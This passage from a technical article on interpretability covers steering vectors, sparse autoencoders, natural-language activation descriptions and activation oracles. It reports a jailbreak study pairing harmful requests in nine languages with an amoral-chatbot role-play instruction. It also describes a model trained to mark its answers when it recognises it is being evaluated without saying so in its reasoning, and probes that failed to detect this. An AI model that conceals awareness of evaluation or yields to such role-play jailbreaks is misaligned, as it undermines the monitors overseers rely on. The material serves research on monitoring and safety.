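A token in an unexpected language isn't necessarily noise, however. In the replication on Qwen3.6-27B, the outside reviewer's team found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as unlabelled lines of verse. Steering against these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context, though the finding is preliminary.

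Steering along the directions did change the model's behaviour. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with an instruction to play an amoral chatbot. The model gave clear harmful help 51.1 per cent of the time without steering, 22.9 per cent with a strong push towards the assistant end, and 57.7 per cent with a push away from it. This result is compatible with a list headed by "recommendations", but a reader wouldn't have predicted it from that list. The lists also don't explain why pushing away from the assistant end along a language's own direction raised harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than pushing along the English one.

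### Splitting a steering vector into features

Sparse autoencoders offer a vocabulary that isn't limited to tokens. In its simplest form, the network converts an activation $x$ into feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. That suits activations, in which a feature is absent or present to some degree, but it doesn't suit differences between activations. Suppose harmful prompts have the mean activation $\mu + 2a$ and harmless ones $\mu + 2c$, where $a$ and $c$ are orthogonal features of equal length. The steering vector is $2a - 2c$. Since the autoencoder can't give a feature negative strength, it can return $2a$ at best, which loses half of the vector's squared length. A reader wouldn't learn that the vector also removes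 $c$.

The offsets are also a problem because they are fitted to states that include the large shared part $\mu$, which subtraction has removed from the steering vector $v$. Features may therefore switch on or off because $\mu$ is missing, not because of anything in $v$. Encoding the individual activations and subtracting one prompt set's average feature strengths from the other's avoids both problems, but the result describes the two sets of prompts and omits whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

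Yoo and colleagues skipped the encoder and ranked features by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and the assistant direction. This allows both positive and negative matches, but features with similar directions all rank highly for the same reason. One feature in the top ten for 24 languages responds to "important nouns, verbs, and other informative words". The descriptions also came from texts that activate each feature, so they describe what the feature detects, not what it makes the model write. The match between a feature for poetic language and tokens such as "eternal" is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. The sparse combinations of lens vectors share the autoencoder's restriction to positive amounts, so a researcher has to decompose $-v$ separately to read the opposite direction.

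### Descriptions in sentences

Other tools replace the list with prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require the description to be true. The descriptions did become more informative during training, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that the two copies could still settle on ungrounded statements that the second has learned to use.

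An activation oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. A steering vector is an unusual input for this kind of tool, because it lacks the component that normal activations share and may have a very different length. A fluent description of it could come mostly from the describing model's own tendencies. It would be safer to add the vector to ordinary activations and compare the descriptions with and without it.

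In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested such readings against a known label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer when it recognised that it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from earlier activations using ten linear classifiers, 22 Jacobian-lens scores, and activation oracles. None of these methods consistently beat chance.

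This failure may not generalise, because Donnelly and colleagues built all the tools on the model as it was before this training, which may have moved the relevant directions. The sign may also stand for something narrower than evaluation. When a system prompt reminded the model of the rule, the sign appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5 per cent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A lens score based on words for "evaluation" could miss a state closer to "exam question".

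*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that tools of this kind were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
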